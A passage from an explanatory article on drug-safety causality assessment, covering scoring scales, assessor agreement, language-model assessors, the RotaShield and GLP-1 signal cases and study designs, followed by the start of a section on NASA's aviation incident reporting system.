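The same thing happened in her liver in all four rows, so "possible" can mean either that the evidence conflicts or that nobody recorded it.

If she had restarted the drug and stayed well, question 4 would have scored −1 and the total would have been 6, which is still "probable", the same verdict as with no rechallenge. Many doctors would count a second exposure without trouble more heavily against the drug, at least if it lasted more than five weeks. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) point out in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* that nobody has justified the scale's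 weights or cut-offs.

### How well do assessors agree?

Studies of agreement usually report kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer dominates. If two assessors each call 90% of cases "possible" at random, they will agree on 82% of cases on average. An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17.

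Naranjo's group had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 published cases, first with the usual definitions of the four categories and six weeks later with the Naranjo scale. Gallagher's group developed the Liverpool tool, a flowchart, after finding Naranjo's questions awkward to apply to children admitted to hospital with suspected reactions. Seven investigators compared the flowchart with Naranjo's scale. LiverTox summarises a Spanish study in which two reviewers assessed 225 suspected liver injuries with both Naranjo's scale and RUCAM, a scale designed for the liver.

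| Study | Method | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues, 63 cases | Category definitions | 0.21–0.37 |
| Same cases | Naranjo scale | 0.69–0.86 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, first 40 cases | Naranjo scale | 0.45 |
| Same cases | Liverpool tool | 0.48 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, 40 new cases | Naranjo scale | 0.44 |
| Same cases | Liverpool tool | 0.60 |
| Spanish study on LiverTox, 225 cases | Naranjo scale | 0.17 |
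| Same cases | RUCAM | 0.71 |

The scale's kappa was highest when its designers applied it to cases selected for publication in medical journals, and much lower in the two later studies. The testing of the Liverpool tool has a similar weakness, because its developers were also the assessors and had used the first 40 cases to design it.

Most of the difficulty comes from question 5, which asks about alternative causes. Naranjo and colleagues found that it produced more disagreement than any other question on their scale, and that pharmacists were more likely than physicians to answer "I do not know". An assessor must decide which other causes to consider and how much testing is enough to rule them out, and people with different training will decide differently.

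Agreement can improve if assessors practise together. Ha and colleagues had three experts apply the WHO-UMC categories to a handful of trial cases, and the experts missed the study's modest target for agreement. After discussing their differences, they reached a kappa of 0.64 on a second set and 0.76 in the main study of 337 drug-event pairs. This shows that a team can learn to apply the same conventions, though another team might settle on different ones.

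Assessors could all agree and still be wrong, because no independent test can show which suspected reactions are real, as Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged. The proportion of "definite" verdicts also depends heavily on the method. On the first 40 children's cases, the seven Liverpool investigators gave that verdict in 8 of 280 assessments with the Naranjo scale and in 125 of 280 with their own tool. They had already revised an early draft of the tool because it rated 85% of another set of cases "definite", which they thought was too many. A "definite" verdict therefore describes a pattern of evidence, and nobody has measured how often such verdicts are right.

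### Language models as assessors

The main American database received more than two million reports in 2025, far more than experts can assess by hand. Some centres already automate part of the work. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) describes a centre in Porto that cut processing times from days to hours with a Bayesian network, a probability model whose structure experts defined. Several groups have also tried language models and judged them by how well they agreed with human experts.

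In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026) used 150 reports to test three small models trained on medical text. The best combination of model and prompt matched the experts' Naranjo category in 63.3% of cases. When information was missing, the experts often answered "unknown", while the models tended to answer confidently.

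A follow-up, *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026), tested a larger general model, GPT-5.2, on 723 reports. At the study's default setting, the model and the experts agreed on the final category in 45% of cases. Their total scores had almost no correlation (r = 0.08). One reason was that the reports seldom gave treatment dates, so the experts scored 0 on question 2 in 99% of cases, while the model often inferred from context that the drug came first and awarded 2 points.

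Agreement rose to 72% on 100 of the cases when the researchers varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. But they searched for temperatures whose answers matched the experts' answers on those same cases. Nobody could do that with a new report, and they found no temperature that worked better in general. The 72% therefore doesn't estimate how well the model would perform in practice.

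Ha and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Google on the WHO-UMC categories, using six prompt styles. They chose reports with complete treatment dates, which made the task easier than usual. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 80%, and the best kappa was 0.64. The experts had rated 61% of the drug-event pairs "unlikely", so always giving that answer would have been more accurate than the weakest combination of model and prompt. The most accurate combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash with several rounds of step-by-step reasoning, matched the experts on 90% of the "unlikely" pairs but only 28% of the "possible" ones.

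*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) reports the highest agreement with experts on the Naranjo scale. One agent searched the literature, one checked the drug's label, one looked for objective evidence and one reasoned about the case. The final categories matched the experts' for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event combinations, with a kappa of 0.59. However, the study's junior assessor, who had also drafted the expert reference scores, assigned the points after reading the agents' reasoning.

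Agreement was again weak on alternative causes, with a kappa of only 0.27 despite 85.4% raw agreement. On five other questions, including the one on rechallenge, both sides scored every combination 0, so their perfect agreement shows only that the reports had no information on those points. A stronger model may reason better about alternative causes, but it can't recover dates or test results that nobody recorded.

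It is also unclear how accurate such models could become, because experts can disagree with each other. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Arimone and colleagues in which five senior experts independently assessed 31 drug-event combinations and agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.05). A model that agrees with one panel 80% of the time has learned to judge like that panel, but another panel might have given different answers. For now, Ha and colleagues recommend using such models for preliminary sorting, with experts reviewing any case a model calls "possible".

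### Anecdotes that need no further study

All these methods assume that a single case leaves room for doubt. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some do not. Their examples rely on physical traces that link the drug to the injury, and less on timing or on what happened after the patient stopped the drug. They describe four classes:

- **The drug is in the lesion.** A patient taking triamterene, a diuretic, develops a stone in the urinary tract, and analysis shows that the stone consists mostly of triamterene.
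- **The place or pattern of the injury identifies the drug.** Someone holds an aspirin tablet against the gum and gets an ulcer in the mouth.
- **A test reproduces the damage.** In photopatch testing for an allergy that needs both a drug and light, a doctor applies the drug to the skin and exposes the area to ultraviolet light. Other patches, with an inactive substance or without light, serve as controls.
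- **The infection came from the product.** The patient's infection must involve the same organism as the product. One example would be an infection with BCG, a live bacterium that doctors use against bladder cancer, in a patient who has received it.

The argument is convincing for cases like these, because a triamterene stone could not form without triamterene. A trial with thousands of patients would add nothing to that conclusion. Such cases could also provide a set of known true reactions, which the reliability studies lacked. Aronson and Hauben suggest using them to test whether signal-detection systems work.

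The first limit is that a drug may leave a trace without having caused the harm. If triamterene is only a minor part of a stone, it may have settled on one that was already forming, which Aronson and Hauben call the "innocent bystander" problem. The second limit is that a trace may not show which part of the treatment caused the harm. When an injection kills the tissue around the site, the needle, the volume of fluid and the drug may each have contributed. Other injection-site reactions may come from latex in the vial's stopper. A doctor can therefore be sure that the injection did the harm without knowing whether a different formulation would have prevented it.

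The third class also goes beyond the usual anecdote, because a photopatch test with controls is a small experiment on one patient. The proof comes from that experiment as well as the patient's story.

Most suspected reactions leave no such trace. A liver injured by a drug can look much like one injured by a virus, so the woman's case would not qualify as definitive even with a positive rechallenge. Aronson and Hauben acknowledge that even a definitive case leaves the size of the risk unknown. The triamterene stone proves that the drug can form stones, but not whether it does so in one patient per hundred or one per million, and those rates would call for very different responses.

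### "It caused this case" and "it raises the risk"

Whether the drug caused this woman's injury is a separate question from whether it makes liver injury more common in a population. Both are about what would have happened without the drug.

A drug can cause individual cases of an illness while making the illness rarer overall. Anticoagulants prevent strokes caused by blood clots, but they also cause some strokes through bleeding. Suppose 10,000 patients would have 400 strokes without treatment, and an anticoagulant prevents 250 of these but causes 30 others. The treated patients then have 180 strokes. The drug has more than halved their risk of stroke, but a doctor who blames it for one of the 30 is still right.

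Knowing that a drug raises risk across a group also doesn't show that it caused a particular case. Suppose that 30 of 100,000 people who take the blood-pressure drug suffer a liver injury within a year, compared with 10 in an otherwise identical group not taking it. The drug triples the risk, and at least 20 of the 30 injuries would not have happened that year without it, but the comparison doesn't identify which ones. If all we knew about the woman was that she was one of the 30, the probability that the drug was responsible would be at least two-thirds. A positive rechallenge would raise that probability, and a positive test for a hepatitis virus would lower it.

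The answers differ less when an illness is extremely rare without the drug. If the untreated group had no injuries over many years, almost every case among the treated patients would be due to the drug. This is why a few reports of a very unusual reaction can be stronger evidence than hundreds of reports of headache.

According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* page, its staff use the WHO-UMC categories for single reports and the Bradford Hill criteria for a series of reports. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill published his criteria in 1965. They include timing, dose and plausibility, which also apply to one patient. Other criteria are the strength of an association and its consistency across studies, which a single case cannot show.

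Regulators have nevertheless often acted on case reports before anyone had measured the risk. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a review of withdrawals between 1953 and 2013, found that case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of the products. They were the main source of information for 85% of products in the 1950s and 35% since 2000, although the later figure is based on few products.

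## What happens after a drug signal is taken seriously?

Researchers need a confirmatory study to find out how much a drug raises the risk of a reaction, and much of the work of designing one is finding a fair comparison.

### Ways to test a signal

If regulators confirm the signal about the new blood-pressure drug and liver injury, the most direct test is a cohort study, which follows people who take the drug and people who don't, and counts the injuries in each group. The previous section's figures of 30 injuries per 100,000 users and 10 per 100,000 others give a relative risk of 3 and an extra risk of 20 per 100,000.

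The two groups may have differed before anyone took the drug, for instance in their age or their other medicines. Statistical adjustment can account for these differences only if they were recorded. Researchers therefore often compare new users of the drug with people who have just started a different drug for the same condition, since these patients are probably similar even in ways that nobody recorded.

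A case-control study works backwards from the illness. Researchers might find 400 patients with acute liver injury and 1,600 people of similar age and background without it, then look up who had taken the drug. If 24 of the patients and 32 of the controls had taken it, the odds ratio is:

(24 × 1,568) / (376 × 32) ≈ 3.1

For a rare illness, the odds ratio from a case-control study is close to the relative risk. The design is efficient, because a cohort study would need about 80,000 users of the drug to observe 24 injuries. On its own, however, a case-control study doesn't give the extra risk per user, and it can mislead if the controls don't represent the population the patients came from.

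A self-controlled case series includes only patients who had the injury, and compares each patient's time when the drug could have caused it with the rest of that patient's time. Suppose 38 patients each took the drug for 12 weeks of a year. If 18 of the injuries began during those 12 weeks and 20 during the other 40, the rates are 1.5 and 0.5 injuries a week, again a ratio of 3. Lasting traits such as sex, genes and chronic illness cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in both periods, but a passing infection could. The method must also be adjusted if the injury affects later treatment, since few doctors would start the drug in a patient whose liver had just failed.

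Randomised trials offer the best protection against hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, because chance decides who gets the drug. But most are too small to detect rare harms. If a drug injures 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including even one injury. Analysts can pool many trials to get more events. They compare treated and untreated patients within each trial before combining the results, so that differences between trials don't look like effects of the drug. Pooling can't show how the drug affects patients whom all the trials excluded.

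### Sentinel and DARWIN EU

Starting a study from scratch can take years. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) describes a 1963 report that linked the contraceptive pill to a heart attack. Researchers took seven years to verify the link, and it was generally accepted only after controlled studies, 13 years after the report.

Regulators now have standing networks that can start sooner. The FDA built Sentinel after a 2007 law required it to develop a way to monitor drugs using existing health data. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but convert them to a common format. The FDA sends them a program that selects patients and counts events, each runs it locally, and the FDA combines the results. In 2022, the EMA set up a similar network, DARWIN EU, which draws on records from hospitals, general practices, insurers and disease registries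 in several European countries.

These networks save the time needed to recruit patients, and they supply the exposure figures that report databases lack. They are less useful if the records don't capture the harm. An insurance claim shows that a hospital treated someone for liver injury, but it may not include the blood tests that would confirm the diagnosis. A symptom the patient never mentions to a doctor leaves no claim.

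### RotaShield and bowel obstruction

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Each year in the late 1990s, it put about 50,000 American children in hospital and killed 20 to 40. On 31 August 1998 the FDA licensed the first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield, which infants swallowed in three doses.

Earlier trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines had given a faint warning. Intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, developed in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 in the control group, a difference well within chance. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, all five cases followed a second or third dose, whereas the risk later turned out to be greatest after the first. Wyeth still listed intussusception in the package insert as a possible reaction, and the government's vaccine advisers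 asked for monitoring.

#### From the first reports to the suspension

Between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999, the US vaccine-reporting system, VAERS, received 10 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after vaccination with the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield. In the previous eight years, it had received four such reports for all other vaccines (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked the health insurer Kaiser Permanente for data from a study already under way in Northern California and began two larger studies.

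By 7 July the number of infants had reached 15. Thirteen had fallen ill after their first dose, and 12 had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Eight needed surgery, another lost 18 centimetres of bowel, and all 15 recovered.

It was hard to tell whether 15 was too many. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses. Counting one week after each dose gives about 29,000 infant-years. Before the vaccine existed, New York had 51 infant hospitalizations for intussusception per 100,000 infant-years. At that rate, about 15 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose. VAERS had 11 comparable cases, so the raw count was not above the expected number.

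That calculation favored the vaccine for several reasons. A later study found that VAERS had received reports of only 47% of the cases that followed RotaShield. At that rate, 11 reports would mean about 23 real cases. The number of doses was also uncertain. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) put it at about 1 million, which would lower the expected number of cases to 10. Finally, the CDC had used an average rate for the whole first year of life, but half of the infants in the reports were three months old or younger. That is younger than the peak age of five to nine months given in *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*.

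Early data from two other places also suggested a link. At Kaiser, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants. The higher rate was based on a single case, and the 95% interval for the age-adjusted relative risk ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had three cases within a week of a dose, for a rate of 292. Neither result could establish a link alone, but the CDC was struck by the agreement between the three sources.

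On 16 July 1999 the CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November. It said the evidence suggested a causal link but did not establish one. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so infants would lose little protection from a short delay, and the CDC expected more data before the season began. Wyeth stopped distributing the vaccine.

#### From the suspension to the withdrawal

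The larger studies left little doubt that the vaccine was the cause:

| Design | Infants studied | Increase after the first dose (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Case-control, 19 states | 429 with the obstruction, 1,763 matched controls | 37-fold on days 3–7 (12.6–110.1) |
| Self-controlled case series, same states | Infants with the obstruction | 29-fold on days 3–14 (16.1–53.6) |
| Cohort, 10 managed care organisations | 463,277, of whom 56,253 had received the vaccine | 30-fold on days 3–7 (8.8–104.9) |

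The three designs have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Vaccinated infants in the case-control study tended to come from better-off families with a lower risk of the obstruction. That could distort a comparison between infants, but not one between different weeks in the same infant's life. The cohort study first identified 67 cases from computerised diagnoses, but the researchers could confirm only 60% of them when they checked the medical charts.

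Timing also mattered. In the case-control study, 17% of the infants with the obstruction and 13% of the controls had received the vaccine at some point, an odds ratio of only 1.4. The researchers found a strong effect when they looked at the days just after the first dose.

The 37-fold increase applied to a few days in which the obstruction is normally very rare, so it added few cases. Experts at a 2001 workshop, which Peter and Myers summarise, settled on about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000. The CDC's first estimates had been higher, at 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 5,000.

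Some researchers doubted that the vaccine had added any cases in the long run. They had compared hospital admissions across whole states before and during its use and found little or no increase. They suggested that it might only have brought forward obstructions that would have happened anyway. But only about 13% of infants had received the vaccine, so one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants would raise the national total by 3 or 4%, which normal variation between years could hide. If the vaccine had only changed the timing, vaccinated infants should also have had fewer obstructions than others after the first three weeks. In the cohort study they did not, though the numbers were small. The workshop's experts called the idea of a change in timing intriguing but unproven.

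According to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*, Wyeth withdrew RotaShield on 15 October 1999. A week later, the government's advisers withdrew their recommendation. Ten months had passed since the first VAERS report, and the main studies did not appear in journals until 2001. By the end of 1999, VAERS held 112 reports of infants who had fallen ill before mid-August, up from 15 in early July. Most of the increase probably came from doctors and parents reporting older cases after hearing about the problem.

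### GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts

GLP-1 receptor agonists imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and reduces appetite. They include semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, and liraglutide, sold for weight loss as Saxenda. PRAC began a review in July 2023 after the Icelandic medicines agency raised reports of suicidal thoughts and self-injury in people taking these two drugs. Authorities had retrieved about 150 reports for analysis (EMA, 2023). The FDA opened its own investigation the same month. That year, Reuters counted 265 American reports since 2010 for these or similar medicines, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*.

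This signal was harder to judge than RotaShield's. Suicidal thoughts are much more common than intussusception, and they leave no visible trace and have no typical delay after a dose. Depression is also common among people with obesity or diabetes, so some of the drug's millions of users would have had such thoughts without it. The Pharmacist quotes the EMA as saying at the time that it was unclear whether the cases came from the medicines, the patients' underlying conditions or something else.

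PRAC asked the manufacturers for more data in November 2023. By April 2024 it had those data, a large database analysis by outside researchers and a study by EMA. PRAC concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link and asked for no change to the product information (EMA, 2024). The British regulator agreed in September, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA finds no link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicidal behaviour* (2024).

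In the United States, by contrast, the labels of three weight-loss products, Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound (tirzepatide), had warned of suicidal thoughts and behaviour since approval. The wording came from experience with older weight-loss medicines, many of which work differently. The labels of GLP-1 drugs for diabetes carried no such warning. The FDA therefore had to decide whether to keep a warning that was not based on studies of these drugs.

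The FDA's first look at the trials, published in January 2024, found no association, but each trial had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. The FDA (2026) described two larger, later analyses in an announcement on 13 January 2026.

The agency pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, of whom 60,338 had received a GLP-1 drug. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. It also used Sentinel to compare 1,161,983 people with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who had started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes medicine. After adjusting for initial differences between the groups, it found no higher risk of intentional self-harm in the GLP-1 group, either overall or among those who also had obesity.

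Each analysis fills some of the other's gaps. Randomisation protects the trial comparison from hidden differences between patients, but trials of weight-loss drugs have usually excluded people with recent serious psychiatric illness. The Sentinel study covers ordinary patients, but its insurance claims record only self-harm that led to medical care and miss most suicidal thoughts. The study also included only people with diabetes, while the warning was on products for weight loss. The FDA's announcement gives no relative risks or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how large an increase in risk the data would rule out. Still, the FDA's conclusion matches those of the European and British regulators, and a large effect would have been hard to miss in so many patients.

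The FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning from all three labels. It took two and a half years to reach that decision, whereas PRAC had taken nine months to decide against adding a warning. The agencies had different evidence and different questions, but an agency that removes a warning also accepts responsibility if the warning later proves justified.

### How often does anyone follow up?

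The suspected reactions to RotaShield and the GLP-1 drugs were examined in large studies, but most suspected reactions are not. In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Loke, Price and colleagues (2006) searched in 2003 for follow-up work on 63 new suspected reactions that five medical journals had published in 1997. Nobody had evaluated 52 of them (83%) in detail. Controlled studies supported the link to the drug in three cases.

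Drug reference books included some suspected reactions that no study had confirmed. Of the 48 drugs listed in the books, 15 gained an entry on the suspected reaction in the Medicines Compendium and seven in the British National Formulary. In each book, only one of these entries concerned a reaction that a study had confirmed. A doctor who looked up one of these drugs could read about a reaction without knowing that the evidence was a single published case.

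Venning's older survey gives an idea of how many such reports are false alarms. He collected first reports of suspected reactions from four journals in 1963 and checked what had become of them 18 years later. Of 47 anecdotal reports, he considered 28 convincing from the start. Some described an immediate collapse or an injury where the drug had touched the body. Others had a positive rechallenge or a known pharmacological mechanism. The other 19 needed verification, and only seven had been verified.

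Venning could therefore say that 35 of 47 reports were correct, or that up to 12 of the 19 doubtful ones were false alarms. He thought the second figure was the one that mattered to a regulator, because the convincing reports needed little further work. The first figure is also less solid than it looks, because he had accepted 28 of the 35 based on the original report. The 12 unverified reactions were not necessarily false alarms. Eight were rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, which may not have occurred again. The others included hair loss on the pill and cancer after a blood-pressure drug. Hair loss and cancer are so common in the population that more anecdotes could never show whether the drugs were responsible.

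The American record is much more recent and concerns signals that the regulator itself had taken up. Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed 603 potential signals that the FDA had found in its drug database and published between 2008 and 2019. They then searched for independent evidence on a subset of 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. Each percentage has its own denominator:

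| Outcome by December 2021 | Signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **All signals, 2008–2019** | | |
| FDA had resolved the signal | 413 of 603 | 68.5% |
| Regulatory action followed | 322 of 413 resolved | 78.0% |
| Label change followed | 319 of 413 resolved | 77.2% |
| **Subset from 2014–15** | | |
| FDA had resolved the signal | 76 of 82 | 92.7% |
| Relevant published research existed | 57 of 76 resolved | 75.0% |
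| At least one study corroborated the FDA's action | 17 of 57 with research | 29.8% |
| Relevant public Sentinel assessment existed | 4 of 76 resolved | 5.3% |
| Sentinel assessment corroborated the FDA's action | 0 of 4 with an assessment | 0% |

Many of the unresolved signals were simply recent. Among those at least three years old, the FDA had resolved 93%.

In the last row, Sentinel failed to corroborate the FDA's action in four cases, and the other 72 resolved signals had no public assessment. The 29.8% figure doesn't mean that the FDA was wrong about the rest, since many signals may never have had an adequate test. Of the 1,712 publications the search found, 70% were case reports or case series. Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest that the FDA may act on evidence it does not publish, or that it may need to evaluate signals more thoroughly. Their results are consistent with either explanation.

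### How a finding reaches patients

Most regulatory actions change the information that comes with a drug. The regulator may add a side effect to the label, strengthen a warning, lower the maximum dose or advise testing patients before treatment. If doctors need to know quickly, it may issue a public safety notice or have the manufacturer write to them directly. In Dhodapkar and colleagues' sample, 59 of the 413 resolved signals (14.3%) led to a public communication from the FDA. Doctors who receive a letter do not have to reply, whereas aviation investigators track the response to each safety recommendation.

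A regulator can also limit a drug to certain patients, or allow only specially trained doctors to prescribe it. In the United States, such restrictions can form part of a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a safety programme the manufacturer must run. Suspension and withdrawal are the last resort. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, by Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, found that liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal. The evidence usually included case reports, as the previous section described.

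The FDA also publishes potential signals every quarter while it is still evaluating them. Its page *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* stresses that a listing does not mean the drug has the risk and is not advice for patients to stop treatment.

### Why regulators act before a study is finished

Waiting for proof is also a decision, because patients continue to take the drug in the meantime. Let p be the probability that the signal is real, H the harm that the drug would do during the wait if it is, and B the benefit that patients would lose if the regulator suspended it. Measured on the same scale, suspension makes sense if:

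p × H > B

In July 1999, it was uncertain whether the RotaShield vaccine caused harm, but suspending it would sacrifice little benefit because rotavirus would not return in most states for months. The same evidence in November would have made suspension harder to justify. For a cancer drug with no substitute, the benefit could be so large that even probable harm would justify only a warning.

A label change has a low B because patients can still get the drug, which probably helps explain why 319 of the FDA's 322 actions included one. But a warning can still do harm. HMP Global Learning Network (2026) suggests that the suicide warning on GLP-1 drugs may have made patients anxious and reluctant to take them, or led patients to blame the drugs for psychiatric symptoms they already had. Nobody seems to have measured how many patients went without treatment as a result. Unneeded warnings also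 make labels longer, and doctors may then overlook the warnings that matter.

Acting early on a signal can make it harder to find out whether it was true. One of Venning's 1963 reports concerned liver damage from the antidepressant phenoxypropazine. The drug left the market because related drugs had caused the same injury, and after that no one could verify the report. Investigators of the RotaShield vaccine avoided this problem because hundreds of thousands of infants had already received it.

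Even a correct signal can lead to a harmful decision. At one extra obstruction per 10,000 infants, vaccinating the roughly 4 million babies born in the United States each year would have caused about 400 cases. Peter and Myers give a death rate of 0.3% for the condition in developed countries, which implies about one death a year. Rotavirus was killing 20 to 40 American children annually, and in trials the vaccine had prevented almost all hospital admissions for it. A simple count of deaths would have favoured keeping RotaShield. The CDC explains that the advisers also considered how serious the obstruction was, and the perception that rehydration could prevent most severe complications of the virus.

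The balance was very different in poor countries. Peter and Myers put worldwide deaths from rotavirus at 452,000 a year, or about 350 for every 100,000 births. If the vaccine had caused obstructions at the American rate and 54% of the affected infants had died, the highest death rate they mention for developing countries, it would have killed about 5 infants per 100,000. Preventing only a tenth of rotavirus deaths would have saved about 35. Nobody knew whether the vaccine would work as well there or carry the same risk, so this comparison is rough.

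CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* (1999) acknowledged that withdrawing the recommendation might not suit countries with more rotavirus disease. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* describes how the American decision still affected the vaccine's use in those countries, a consequence that people had foreseen but not intended.

The next two rotavirus vaccines reached the American market in 2006 and 2008. Their manufacturers had to test them in trials with more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk as large as RotaShield's, according to a report by the Sentinel Initiative. The trials found no clear increase in intussusception. Studies after licensing did find an increase, which NEJM Journal Watch puts at 1 to 7 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated children in developed countries, compared with about 10 for RotaShield. Regulators kept both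 vaccines on the market.

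## How does aviation collect and sort its incident reports?

Many aviation reports describe near misses, whereas drug-safety reports usually describe patients who have already been harmed. In the United States, people can report near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which now receives well over 100,000 reports a year.

### Why NASA runs the system

In May 1975, a few months after the crash of TWA Flight 514, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, many in the industry were still wary of giving sensitive information to the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. The FAA pays for the work.

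Reporters have two legal protections. A federal regulation prohibits the FAA from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, to take action against someone. But the FAA may learn of the same violation from another source, such as radar. In that case it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if they meet the conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

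- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they should have noticed it

Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, ASRS forwards accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

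A pilot's account in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* shows how the waiver works. Another radio call cut off part of a controller's message, and the pilot mistook an instruction to remain clear of controlled airspace for a clearance and entered it. By reporting promptly, the pilot gained limited immunity, and NASA learned of a misunderstanding that could happen to others. The waiver probably also skews the reports towards violations that someone else might have noticed, since pilots most need protection for those.

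NASA protects identities in several steps. It detaches the strip at the top of the form, which has the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers, then stamps it and returns it as proof of submission. Analysts then remove the names of people and companies and any detail that could identify the reporter indirectly, and they make dates and times less precise. Finally, NASA destroys the original report.

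ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. The annual number fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and was back up to 106,087 in 2023. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, which uses figures up to September 2025, puts the 2025 total at up to 126,000. Airlines collect about 85% of reports through their own programmes and pass them on to ASRS. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

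### From report to alert

In April 2024, an airline pilot reported a close call while approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. A cockpit warning alerted the crew to a helicopter about 300 ft below them. They never saw it, and air traffic control had not mentioned it. The pilot suggested better separation between landing aircraft and the helicopters that fly along the river. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on a later accident at the same airport, reproduces the pilot's account.

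Two analysts screen every report of this kind within five working days to decide how urgent it is and how much further work it needs. Most of the analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. If a controller has reported the same event, they combine the two accounts into one record.

Analysts then choose some reports for full analysis and code the details using fixed categories. They may telephone the reporter to clarify something, but they have to call before NASA returns the strip with the telephone number, because nobody can trace the reporter afterwards. After a final check of the coding, the record goes into a public database. The FAA says fewer than 20% of reports get this far, although NASA keeps a broad classification of all of them. The results of a database search therefore depend on which reports the analysts chose, as well as on what people chose to report.

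If a report describes a hazard that needs action, NASA can alert an organisation that can address it. It uses alert bulletins for time-critical problems and "For Your Information" notices for less urgent ones, and discusses some of them in a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists 36 alerts for February 2026, when 8,846 reports arrived, or about one alert for every 250.

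NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem. After a 2023 notice about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Safety Models* cites older studies in which 40% of users took action after an alert bulletin. Some of the other users may have checked and found nothing to fix.

### Questionnaires for people who reported the same kind of event

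Free-text reports leave gaps. If a pilot who flew into bad weather doesn't mention a weather briefing, the pilot may not have had one or may not have thought it worth writing down. To fill these gaps, researchers running a structured call-back study contact people who reported one kind of event and ask them all the same questions.

The FAA requested and paid for a study of this kind on weather encounters in general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military. AIN's *NASA Studying Weather-encounter Incidents* (2006) told pilots that they might receive a follow-up request if they reported such an encounter between April and September. ASRS staff picked suitable reports from the incoming mail and telephoned the reporters. Those who agreed received a written questionnaire, which ASRS had developed with two FAA groups, one of them the Civil Aerospace Medical Institute.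 NASA added the answers from 100 respondents to the anonymised reports.

With the questionnaire, researchers can count how many of the 100 pilots had a briefing, which they couldn't do from narratives that mention briefings only now and then. But all 100 chose to report and then agreed to answer, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who met similar weather without trouble. Suppose 60 of the 100 had skipped the briefing. That would suggest a cause worth testing, but if 60% of pilots who flew safely had also skipped it, the briefing might make no difference.

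Other studies run continuously. Since 2007, ASRS has examined reports of aircraft hitting another aircraft's turbulent wake, and it sends the FAA quarterly summaries of factors such as spacing, aircraft type and runway layout.

### What the reports can and cannot show

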